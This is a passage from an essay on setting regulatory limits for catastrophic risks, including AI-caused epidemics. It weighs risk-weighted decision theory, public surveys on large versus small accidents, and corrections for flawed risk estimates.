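| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 80,000 | 300 |
| 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | 40 billion | about 400 |

Both theories give the risk of 200 million deaths priority over the 200 certain deaths, as Sunstein does. But squaring the death toll makes that risk a million times as bad as the certain deaths, while risk-weighting makes it only twice as bad.

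### How steep a line risk-weighting supports

The function p² weights a rare disaster by its chance of happening at least once in two independent trials, which is at most double its probability. This is true whether the disaster would kill 200 people or 200 million. A regulator who capped risk-weighted deaths for one rare hazard at a time would therefore halve the permitted frequency at every death toll. The criterion line would be lower, but its slope would still be 1. A more cautious function such as p³ would triple the weight instead. To match a slope of 2 between 50 deaths and a million, each death in the larger disaster would need 20,000 times the weight of a death in the smaller one.

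Risk-weighting does slightly favour small accidents over large ones once deaths from other causes are included. Suppose a country's yearly deaths from all other causes vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10,000. An accident that kills 50 people is tiny relative to that variation, so p² raises its weight by only about a tenth of a percent. A disaster that kills a million is far larger than the variation, so its weight almost doubles. Over that range, the effect is equivalent to a slope of about 1.07, less than the 1.13 that the Ebola estimate implied for indirect deaths.

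In the city of a million people, a 1 in a million yearly risk of everyone dying together counts as two deaths a year under the p² weighting, while independent risks of the same size count as about 1.5. To replace the shared risk with independent ones, a planner using this weighting would accept an increase of just over a third in each person's risk. With squared disutility, the planner would accept an almost 1,000-fold increase.

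Buchak's theory allows functions that produce a slope of 2. One is r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which treats a 1 in a million chance of disaster as if it were 1 in 1,000. Sunstein's third problem then counts as 200,000 deaths. But a planner with this function would let one person die for certain to remove a 1 in a million chance that 2,000 people die, which amounts to 0.002 expected deaths. The function would also multiply the weight of a 1 in a million risk to a single person by 1,000. A steep line derived this way penalises rarity, and it penalises large disasters only because they are usually rare.

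### The independence axiom

The best-known objection to risk-weighting concerns a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. In a version with lives, a rescuer can save 100 people for certain or draw one of 100 tickets. Ticket 1 saves 1,000 people, ticket 2 saves nobody, and each of the other 98 saves 100. Many people would choose to save 100 for certain. In the second choice, the other 98 tickets save nobody under either option. The rescuer can save 100 people if ticket 1 or 2 is drawn, or 1,000 people only if ticket 1 is drawn. Many people would then choose the chance to save 1,000.

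A planner who weights probabilities by p² makes the same two choices. In the first case, the certain rescue scores 100 and the gamble scores 98.1. In the second, the chance of saving 1,000 scores 0.1 and the other option scores 0.04.

This pattern violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third possibility. In each choice in the example, the last 98 tickets give the same result whichever option the rescuer picks. Only the first two tickets can make a difference, and they offer the same lives in both choices. No disutility function, however curved, can justify preferring the certainty in one choice and the gamble in the other.

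Buchak answers that the last 98 tickets matter because they help to create a guarantee. She treats people's attitude to risk as a third factor in choice, alongside how much they value outcomes and how likely they think each one is. A cautious person looks at the whole spread of results, and a guarantee against bad results is a feature of the whole spread rather than of any single result.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He does this by describing outcomes more finely, so that saving nobody after giving up a sure rescue is worse than just saving nobody. Buchak replies that the resulting numbers mix up two attitudes. In one of her examples, the outcome the person likes least gets a higher value than the one they like best. Finer descriptions seem especially awkward for deaths,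 because the loss to the people who die is the same whether or not the rescuer had a sure rescue to give up.

Philosophers also dispute whether risk-weighting explains Allais's choices at all. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that the theory really applies to complete descriptions of how a life goes, and that on one natural description of the gambles it becomes risk-seeking. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offered two answers, and Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, found problems with both. If they are right, the theory loses some of the examples that made it attractive, though that wouldn't show that a planner who values a guarantee is irrational.

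I find neither side's intuition decisive here, and a regulator shouldn't treat the axiom as settled law.

### One gamble or many

Risk-weighting can also lead someone to reject each gamble in a series but accept the whole series as a package. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) uses this story to test Buchak's theory. To apply it to lives, suppose a government can start a health programme with an even chance of saving 200 people or causing 100 deaths. With p², one programme scores −25, so the government declines it. A hundred independent programmes together score about 4,005, so it would accept them as a package.

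If the programmes come up one at a time and the government judges each on its own, it will decline all hundred and forgo 5,000 expected lives. It can avoid this by picking the best overall plan at the start and sticking to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. The alternative, sophisticated choice, means predicting one's later decisions and working backwards from them. Buchak holds that people who follow her theory can be rational over time on either approach, but the philosopher Rachael Briggs disputes this for sophisticated choice. A regulator can be resolute more easily than most people because it can publish a rule and apply it to every case.

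Thoma argues that resolute choice undermines Buchak's theory, which it was meant to rescue. People make thousands of risky decisions in their lives, and good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many independent gambles. A resolute person who plans for all of them will therefore treat small gambles almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends. Thoma concludes that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative to expected utility theory for such gambles. If people may instead consider as few or as many decisions together as they like, Buchak's theory permits almost any choice and gives little guidance.

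The choice between the road junctions and the chemical store illustrates the argument. Over one year, leaving the store unprotected counts as 11.96 risk-weighted deaths under p², and leaving the junctions alone counts as 11.77, so the agency would narrowly choose to protect the store. Over a century, the figures are about 980 for the store and 1,018 for the junctions, so the agency would rebuild the junctions, as a risk-neutral agency would.

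Averaging works much less well for a disaster that can happen only once. Later good luck cannot offset human extinction, and ordinary variation in road deaths or epidemics is tiny by comparison. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in a million, the chance over a century is about 1 in 10,000, and p² weighting still almost exactly doubles how much it counts. Even a 10 percent chance over the century would count 1.9 times as much as its probability alone would imply.

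Wilkinson proves a more general version of this point in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* One of his examples compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. A planner who uses p² switches to the gamble once the choice comes up 11 times, but one who uses p⁵ needs well over 1,000 repetitions. A long enough series of other risky decisions has a similar effect. But for any fixed number of those decisions, risk-weighting and expected value can still lead to different choices if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson's examples of rare, momentous choices include Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons.

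The long-run argument is therefore a good reason to be risk-neutral about frequent accidents, but not about the disasters that most worry AI developers. Critics of risk aversion need another argument for those disasters, such as one based on the independence axiom, though the weakness of the long-run argument doesn't show that risk aversion is right.

### Choosing for other people

A company that releases a dangerous model gambles mostly with other people's lives, so its managers' own appetite for risk seems a poor guide. Harsanyi and John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know which position in it they would occupy. Buchak (2017) develops this idea in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, arguing that such people would give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Her argument relies on the principle that when we choose for someone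 whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", because she thinks nobody could fault a decision made that way.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds the principle too strong because it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a 1 in a million chance that they would object. His alternative applies only to decisions that might harm someone, and it combines the risk attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious. In his example, the leader of a party of eight roped climbers has no time to consult them. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

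Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think that a duty not to impose serious risks without consent better explains the case of the climbers. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient generally is. They add that deferring to future people's attitudes may be unworkable, because present choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of their cases, a child born now would be cautious and face a risky life, while a different child born later would be bold and have a safe one, so each child's attitude favours having had the other.

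Even if a regulator should defer to people's attitudes to risk, doing so gives little support to a penalty on mass casualties. However cautious the city's inhabitants are, their own chances of survival are no better if the deaths happen separately rather than together. Their caution matters when they weigh the risk against a benefit, such as cheaper medicine. Under p², a small risk of death then counts double, which is a reason to lower the criterion line but not to make it steeper.

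A planner who applies risk-weighting to total deaths instead will sometimes override what everyone wants. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, raises this objection to Buchak's use of the veil, and adds that it can lead to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Pettigrew answers a similar objection by pointing out that other theories also override unanimous preferences. Suppose either Ann or Bob will take a gamble on a coin toss that gives 12 units of wellbeing on heads and −8 on tails. If Ann takes the gamble, Bob gets 0, and if Bob takes it, Ann gets 1. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it, so both want Ann to take it. But however the coin lands, total wellbeing is one unit higher if Bob takes the gamble, so any planner who cares about the total will overrule them.

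That reply is fair when people differ in their attitudes to risk, as Ann and Bob do, but it doesn't help in the city case. Everyone there could have the same attitude, and a risk-weighting planner would still raise each person's chance of death by a third to keep them from dying together.

### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew's main argument targets longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to protect and improve humanity's long-run future. He imagines four possible futures. In the most likely one, humanity has either a long but mediocre existence or a shorter happy one. There is also a 1 in 100 chance of extinction within a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion miserable years, which would be as bad as the happy years would be good.

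A donor can raise or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures adjust in proportion. Under expected utility theory, lowering it is worth about a billion years of life at its best. Under a risk-averse theory with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, where p is a probability, the donor should instead pay to make extinction more likely.

The conclusion depends far more on discounting unlikely good outcomes than on giving extra weight to unlikely bad ones. The function raises the weight of the miserable future by only half but divides the weight of the happy future by about 316, so the happy future, though 100 times as likely, ends up with about a fifth of the miserable one's weight. Pettigrew finds that the conclusion holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but that at this level of caution it fails if the happy future is more than about 2.5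 times as good as he supposed. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, and expects many readers to see it as a refutation of one of the premises.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of a miserable future by making better futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development, all of which could leave survivors in a worse world.

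They also describe a case that counts against risk-weighting. Two planets have a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both become dystopias. A planner who uses p² would reject that gamble for either planet. Humanity, which lives on one of them, can end its own civilisation now, or wait for a 50 percent chance of a technology that would also let it prevent civilisation on the other planet. If it waits, it ends its own civilisation whether or not the technology arrives. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and no civilisation 0, acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. The planner would therefore give up a chance to prevent a gamble it regards as unacceptable, even though waiting has no downside.

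Risk aversion favours a stricter limit on extinction risk from AI only if extinction is the worst outcome under consideration. If the regulator counts only deaths among people now alive, extinction is the worst outcome by definition. A regulator who also counts future generations has to decide whether some futures would be worse than extinction.

### What would settle the dispute

Evidence that most people dislike gambling with lives wouldn't settle whether they are right to. Most people also make Allais's pair of choices, and the dispute is over whether those choices are mistaken. More theorems about repeated gambles wouldn't settle it either, because both sides can accept them and still disagree about a disaster that happens once.

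A convincing argument for or against the independence axiom would do more to settle the question. If the axiom holds for choices made on other people's behalf, risk-weighting fails, and a planner who wants a steep line has to defend a disutility function that rises faster than the death toll. If the axiom fails, a planner may give rare disasters extra weight but has to say how much. A weighting function of p² barely changes the slope. To defend slope 2 by risk-weighting, a planner would have to show that it is reasonable to let one person die for certain to avoid a 1 in a million chance of 2,000 deaths.

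## What people choose between one large accident and many small ones

Regulators often justify steep criterion lines by saying that the public is especially averse to large accidents. TU Delft gives this reason for a slope of 2, and HSE gives it for the extra weight it puts on such accidents. Surveys can test this claim. If it is false, defenders of a steep line need another argument, such as the extra damage that large disasters do.

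A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences tried to infer the public's attitude from accident statistics, assuming that these reflect what society accepts. It proposed limiting the sum of expected yearly deaths and three times their standard deviation. Under that rule, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths counts about ten times as much as a 1 in 100 chance of one death. But accident statistics also reflect cost, engineering and luck, so they are poor evidence of what people want. Dutch policy was also inconsistent in a way that public preferences seem unlikely to explain. Jongejan points out that the limits for industrial sites penalised large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences gave every death the same value.

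### Asking people directly

For *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10 percent, according to Rheinberger and Treich.

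In 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people a similar question about the London Underground. Only 20 percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. People answered by saying how far they agreed with one statement, so some of the 67 percent may have thought the two equally bad. In answer to a second question, which is easier to interpret, 23 percent wanted to spend a fixed safety budget on large accidents. People valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads because passengers have less control and responsibility, not because Underground accidents can be large.

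People surveyed by Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* placed more value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system than on preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, compared 453 members of the Swedish public with 194 officials who worked in fire and rescue services. Respondents imagined they were policymakers choosing between preventing one large accident and preventing many small ones, with the same number of lives saved either way. The most common answer among the public was to prevent the small accidents, though many people rated the projects equally. The officials were more inclined than the public to prioritize the large accident. About 40 percent of them chose to prevent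 it, 40 percent chose to prevent the small ones and 20 percent had no preference.

Two other studies estimated an exponent for each respondent by asking for the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad. In both, most people's answers implied an exponent below 1. In a separate experiment on road safety, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84. If that figure held for larger accidents, one that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 330 separate deaths. But the experiment covered between one and six deaths a year, so it is weak evidence about accidents that kill 1,000.

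Rheinberger's respondents explained afterwards that the authorities should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, but that they saw a rare large one as a random event. But people would probably blame an AI company whose model helped someone start an epidemic.

### One certain death or a hundred small risks

Some of the best-known results concern fairness as much as the size of accidents. In a 1982 note also called *Equity and Public Risk*, Max Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people about a choice that Keeney had discussed, between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. Of the 118, 100 preferred the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice because it rules out more than one death.

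L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later asked 53 people the same kind of question, and 42 preferred the independent risks. Both majorities are too large to be explained by chance, so the results probably differ because of the wording or the kind of people who took part.

Keller and Sarin's most lopsided result came from a scenario in which a disease threatens 100 islanders, half of them northerners and half southerners. A health officer can give everyone a low dose of serum, leaving each person with a 10 percent risk of death, or give all the serum to the northerners, leaving them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with 15 percent. Expected deaths are ten either way. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

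Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses spread out the possible death tolls more. But the increase is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. Even with an exponent of 2, equal doses score 109 and unequal doses 108.75, so a slight preference for fairness would be enough to make people choose equal doses. When Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The choices are therefore evidence that people care about fairness, as Keeney assumed, but almost no evidence of their attitude to catastrophe.

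### The same choice in different words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One programme would certainly save 200. The other would have a 1 in 3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2 in 3 chance of saving nobody. Expected deaths are 400 under both, so a person averse to catastrophe should choose the first.

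When the question described the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the one with a certain outcome. When it described the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. James Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved.

| Wording | Chose the certain programme, 1981 | Chose the certain programme, 2001 |
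|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 68% |
| Deaths | 22% | 23% |
| Both | Not asked | 43% |

Dozens of other studies have found the same effect. A regulator could get evidence of catastrophe aversion by describing survivors, or evidence of the opposite by describing victims. The version that describes both seems the fairest, and in it a modest majority chose the gamble.

Baruch Fischhoff thought that people naturally describe such problems in terms of deaths. In 1983 he varied the death toll from 100 to 100,000, and at least 70 percent of his respondents chose the gamble at every level. This is one of the few experiments that reach the scale of a major disaster, but it described the outcomes as deaths, which makes people more willing to gamble.

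People's answers also depend on which death tolls they have just seen. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed people different sets of past disasters before asking about the disease, and this changed how willing they were to gamble. If attitudes to catastrophe shift this easily, a regulator can't get a stable exponent from a single survey.

### Two findings of catastrophe aversion

The strongest evidence for catastrophe aversion among officials comes from Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*. They surveyed 23 decision makers from the Lyon area, including most of those responsible for industrial risk there (Rheinberger and Treich give the number as 22). They asked each one what chance of an accident with 100 deaths, and of one with 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with 10 deaths. A risk-neutral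 person would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, while someone with an exponent of 2 on deaths would answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The officials were strongly averse to catastrophes, and Hubert and colleagues saw this as support for giving large accidents extra weight. But the officials would have to explain a disaster to the press and perhaps to a court, and their answers may reflect that responsibility rather than a judgement about how bad the deaths are. Their answers also don't show what the public wants, so they offer little support to a regulator who cites public aversion.

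Itaoka, Saito and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay*, surveyed 910 people in Tokyo and Gifu and analysed the answers of 639. Respondents chose between programmes that would raise their taxes and reduce deaths from Japanese power stations. The researchers told them that pollution from fossil fuels killed 1,000 people a year. They also told them that a nuclear disaster had a 30 in a million chance of happening each year and would kill 4,000 people, which comes to 0.12 expected deaths a year.

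Households would pay about 500 yen for each expected death per year prevented from fossil fuels, and more than 30,000 yen for each one prevented from a nuclear disaster. That ratio of about 60 to 1 looks like very strong aversion to catastrophe.

Most of the premium seems to come from people ignoring the probability of the disaster. Its size affected their choices, but its probability had no significant effect. The estimates imply that a household would pay about 1,600 yen to halve the death toll from 4,000 to 2,000. The disaster is so unlikely that this would prevent only 0.06 expected deaths a year, so the household would be paying about 27,000 yen per expected death prevented. If the disaster were rarer and people paid the same amount, the payment per expected death would be higher and the premium would look larger.

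Another version of the survey described two unnamed activities, each with 100 expected deaths a year. One caused routine deaths, and the other had a 1 in 200 yearly chance of killing 20,000 people. This time, people placed no premium on preventing deaths in a disaster. They would pay 433 yen to prevent a routine death and 291 yen to prevent an expected death in the disaster.

Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread of nuclear power explains the aversion, but Itaoka and colleagues found that adding the word "nuclear" did not significantly change how much people would pay. They suspect instead that changes of about one in a million are too small for most people to process. That would make such answers a poor basis for a criterion line, because people who ignore probability would pay nothing to make a disaster ten times rarer.

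Another question in the survey provides some better evidence of aversion. Before the choices began, respondents said whether they would rather prevent routine deaths or an equal number of disaster deaths. About half had no preference, and the rest favoured preventing disaster deaths by roughly two to one. Carlsson and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden, so attitudes may differ between countries or types of accident.

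### Thirteen results to three

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. They conclude that there is more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, and that most participants did not want regulators to penalise large accidents.

The first conclusion is sound, but the count overstates how much people prefer large accidents. It includes the serum story, which is mainly about fairness, and several gambles that described only deaths. In the simpler questions, many people had no preference. The studies show that regulators can't assume the public is especially averse to large accidents, but they don't show that the public would welcome a lenient limit on such accidents.

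All of these choices were hypothetical, and respondents usually didn't have to consider what their decisions would cost society. Experiments with real money avoid hypothetical choices but can't involve deaths. In one of them, people would pay more to insure against losses that hit individuals separately than against those that hit everyone together. This fits a preference for sharing misfortune, though the experiment involved losing money, which is very different from dying.

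Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Larger numbers bring a further problem, because people's feelings don't keep up with the death toll, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Each life seemed to count for less when more people were in danger.

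Numbing may explain why many people treat an accident with 1,000 deaths as less than ten times as bad as one with 100. If so, their answers reflect a limit of imagination more than a considered view that additional deaths matter less. But discounting only the answers that favour large accidents would be unfair, because people also tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they gamble with money. That should make them look more averse to rare disasters than they are.

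### Human extinction and AI

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a study of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked participants whether more is lost in going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead, or from 80 percent dead to extinction. About a quarter of the Americans chose the move to extinction. The share rose to roughly three-quarters when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future.

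This result is consistent with both neutrality and catastrophe aversion. The first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who counts only deaths and is neutral should choose it. So should someone with an exponent of 2, who would score the steps at 0.64 and 0.36. Only an exponent above about 3.1 would make the second step greater. The study shows that most people don't think of lost future generations unless somebody mentions them, which matters for extinction but not for a disaster that kills a million people.

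Polls on AI mostly concern how strict the rules should be. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted government rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

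These results suggest that many Americans would set a low criterion line, but they don't show its slope, because neither poll compared death tolls. Even a poll that asked people what yearly chance of catastrophe they'd tolerate would be hard to use. If Japanese respondents couldn't distinguish between risks of a few in a million despite being given an explanation, American respondents probably can't say whether 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million is low enough for AI.

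### Should these preferences bind a regulator?

There is a democratic case for following the public's priorities. Friedman (2014), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, studied how Americans rank 100 public risks and argues that their priorities mainly reflect value judgements, such as which victims deserve more protection, rather than ignorance about the size of the risks. If so, officials can't dismiss an unusual ranking as a mistake just because it doesn't match the expected deaths.

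But a preference has to be reasonably stable before anyone can follow it. In the disease experiment, the preferred option reversed when the wording changed. Events also change opinions. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, people who lived near a Chinese nuclear plant thought an accident there was much more likely and much less acceptable than before, although their own plant hadn't changed.

A regulator who felt bound to follow the surveys would have to follow them even when they favour leniency. If HSE's benchmark were extended with a slope of 0.84, an accident that killed 5 million people could have a yearly probability of about 1 in 79 million, compared with 1 in 500 million on a neutral line. Few people who cite public aversion to justify steep lines would accept this result, which suggests that public opinion isn't their real reason.

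People may not want regulators to follow their feelings. Carlsson and colleagues asked members of the public and officials to choose between a project that would cut deaths from five to one per 100,000 people and another that would cut them only from five to two but reassure the public more. Large majorities of both groups chose the project that saved more lives, though about a third of the officials preferred the more reassuring one.

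The surveys therefore weaken one argument for penalizing large accidents disproportionately, but they don't show that a proportional or smaller penalty is correct. Someone who expects a huge disaster to destroy hospitals and governments can still defend a disproportionate penalty, because the surveys mostly asked about accidents too small to do that. There is a stronger case for letting public opinion influence how much total risk AI companies may impose, since that depends on what people want from AI and what they would give up for it.

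### A better test for AI

A study that could inform a risk limit for AI would keep expected deaths and each person's risk the same in both options, so that fairness couldn't affect the answers. It would also measure how much worse people consider one large accident than many small ones, not just which option they prefer.

Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. A second system has the same benefits but causes a fixed number of separate deaths every year. Respondents would say how many deaths a year the second system would have to cause to be as bad as the first, and each exponent implies a different answer.

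| Exponent | Separate deaths a year that are as bad as the epidemic risk |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | about 11 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.13 | about 600 |
| 2 | 100 million |

The answer for an exponent of 2 would probably surprise most of its supporters.

The researchers should repeat the question with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Anyone who understands the risk should give an answer ten times as high, and answers that don't change are weak evidence about the slope. Each question should also mention both deaths and survivors, and respondents should have time to discuss it, as jurors do.

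One group should learn that society recovers quickly from the epidemic, and another that hospitals and food supplies fail for years. If the first group answered about 100 and the second several hundred, people would be neutral about whether deaths happen all at once but worried about collapse. A regulator could include the effects of collapse in its estimate of harm. If the first group also answered far above 100, and did so after discussion and in many countries, the claim that the public is averse to large accidents would finally have good evidence.

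## Whether uncertainty about extreme outcomes justifies stricter limits

Survey questions about accidents state exact probabilities, but nobody knows the probability that an AI system will help someone kill a million people. Some people argue that this ignorance justifies very strict limits on the risk of large disasters. They could mean any of four things, and only one is an objection to large death tolls as such.

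| Reason for strictness | What it changes | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to large death tolls | The weight on each death in a large accident | Never, even if someone knew every probability |
| Aversion to unknown probabilities | The weight on hazards with unclear probabilities | When the probabilities become clear |
| Correction for estimates that are too low | The estimated probability | When the estimate allows for its own errors |
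| Keeping options open | The timing of the decision | When waiting would teach nobody anything |

Sunstein supports a premium for avoiding irreversible steps because it keeps options open. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, notes that irreversibility can count on both sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but money spent on insulation or efficient cars can't be recovered either. Similarly, publishing a model's weights is permanent, but delaying a medical model may cause deaths, which are also irreversible. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to wait for a particular test result, but not to make the threshold line permanently steeper.

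### When the calculation might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let p be the report's figure, q the chance that its argument is flawed, and r the chance of catastrophe if it is. The full probability is

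$$(1-q)\,p+q\,r$$

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion according to a report, but the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

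A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

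The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what figure to use for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider in New York State put that risk below 2 in a billion a year, using about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

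Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion, which was lower than the original limit, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw.

Allowing for the chance that an analysis is wrong raises a tiny risk estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher, but it can lower a large one. For example, an analysis might put a risk at 10 percent but have a 30 percent chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 1 percent in that case, the best estimate is 7.3 percent. The correction therefore makes a regulator stricter only about risks that analysts consider very unlikely.

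Cautious inputs are a poor substitute for this correction. Doubling each of five multiplied factors makes the estimate 32 times as high, which overstates the risk if the model is right but may still be far too low if the model omits something. Ord and colleagues prefer several independent arguments. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three, with each later argument needed only if the earlier ones failed. One was that any black holes would evaporate. Another was that if dangerous ones could persist, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

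Even so, there is a limit to how small a risk anyone can demonstrate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote that analysis, has spoken of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, justifying a figure like that would take at least a dozen independent arguments.

### Unknown probabilities

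Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, many people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. A regulator with this attitude would be stricter about a hazard whose probability experts dispute than about one with the same average probability and a long record of accidents.

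One rule for setting limits under uncertainty is to judge each policy by the highest probability of disaster that seems credible. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 5,000, nearly all of it from the fifth estimate. The worst-case rule uses 1 in 1,000, which is five times as strict. This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which experts are credible, since adding one alarmist can change the limit.

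Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, treats decision rules other than expected utility as serious options when information is poor, and reports that they can make a substantial difference to climate policy. But these rules may not match what the public wants. Rheinberger and Treich cite experiments in which people facing unlikely losses tended to prefer an unknown probability to a known one.

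Ambiguity aversion applies to a disputed risk of ten deaths as much as to a disputed risk of ten million, so it doesn't by itself justify a slope above 1. It would steepen the line only because the probabilities of larger disasters are usually less certain. A regulator could address that uncertainty more directly by tightening the limit for any poorly understood hazard and relaxing it when the evidence improves.

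### Charging twice for the same doubt

A regulator who distrusts low risk estimates can raise the estimates or tighten the limit, but doing both can count the same doubt twice. Suppose a developer's analysts put the yearly chance that a model causes an epidemic with 5 million deaths at 1 in a billion, and the regulator raises this to 1 in a million to allow for possible mistakes. The table compares both figures with HSE's benchmark, extended to 5 million deaths.

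| Estimate | Slope 1, limit of 1 in 500 million | Slope 2, limit of 1 in 50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion, uncorrected | Half the limit | 50,000 times the limit |
| 1 in a million, corrected | 500 times the limit | 50 million times the limit |

The correction is enough to reject the model under a neutral line. If the regulator chose slope 2 because analysts tend to underestimate rare disasters, that worry is counted twice, first when the estimate is multiplied by 1,000 and again when the limit is divided by 100,000. There is no double counting if the regulator chose it because an epidemic of that size would also wreck hospitals and food supplies, provided that the 5 million deaths don't already include the effects of that damage.

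A regulator who would return to slope 1 if the probabilities were known exactly is using the steep slope to make up for poor estimates, and should correct the estimates instead. The allowance for error would then shrink as the analysis improves, whereas a steeper limit would remain just as strict.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

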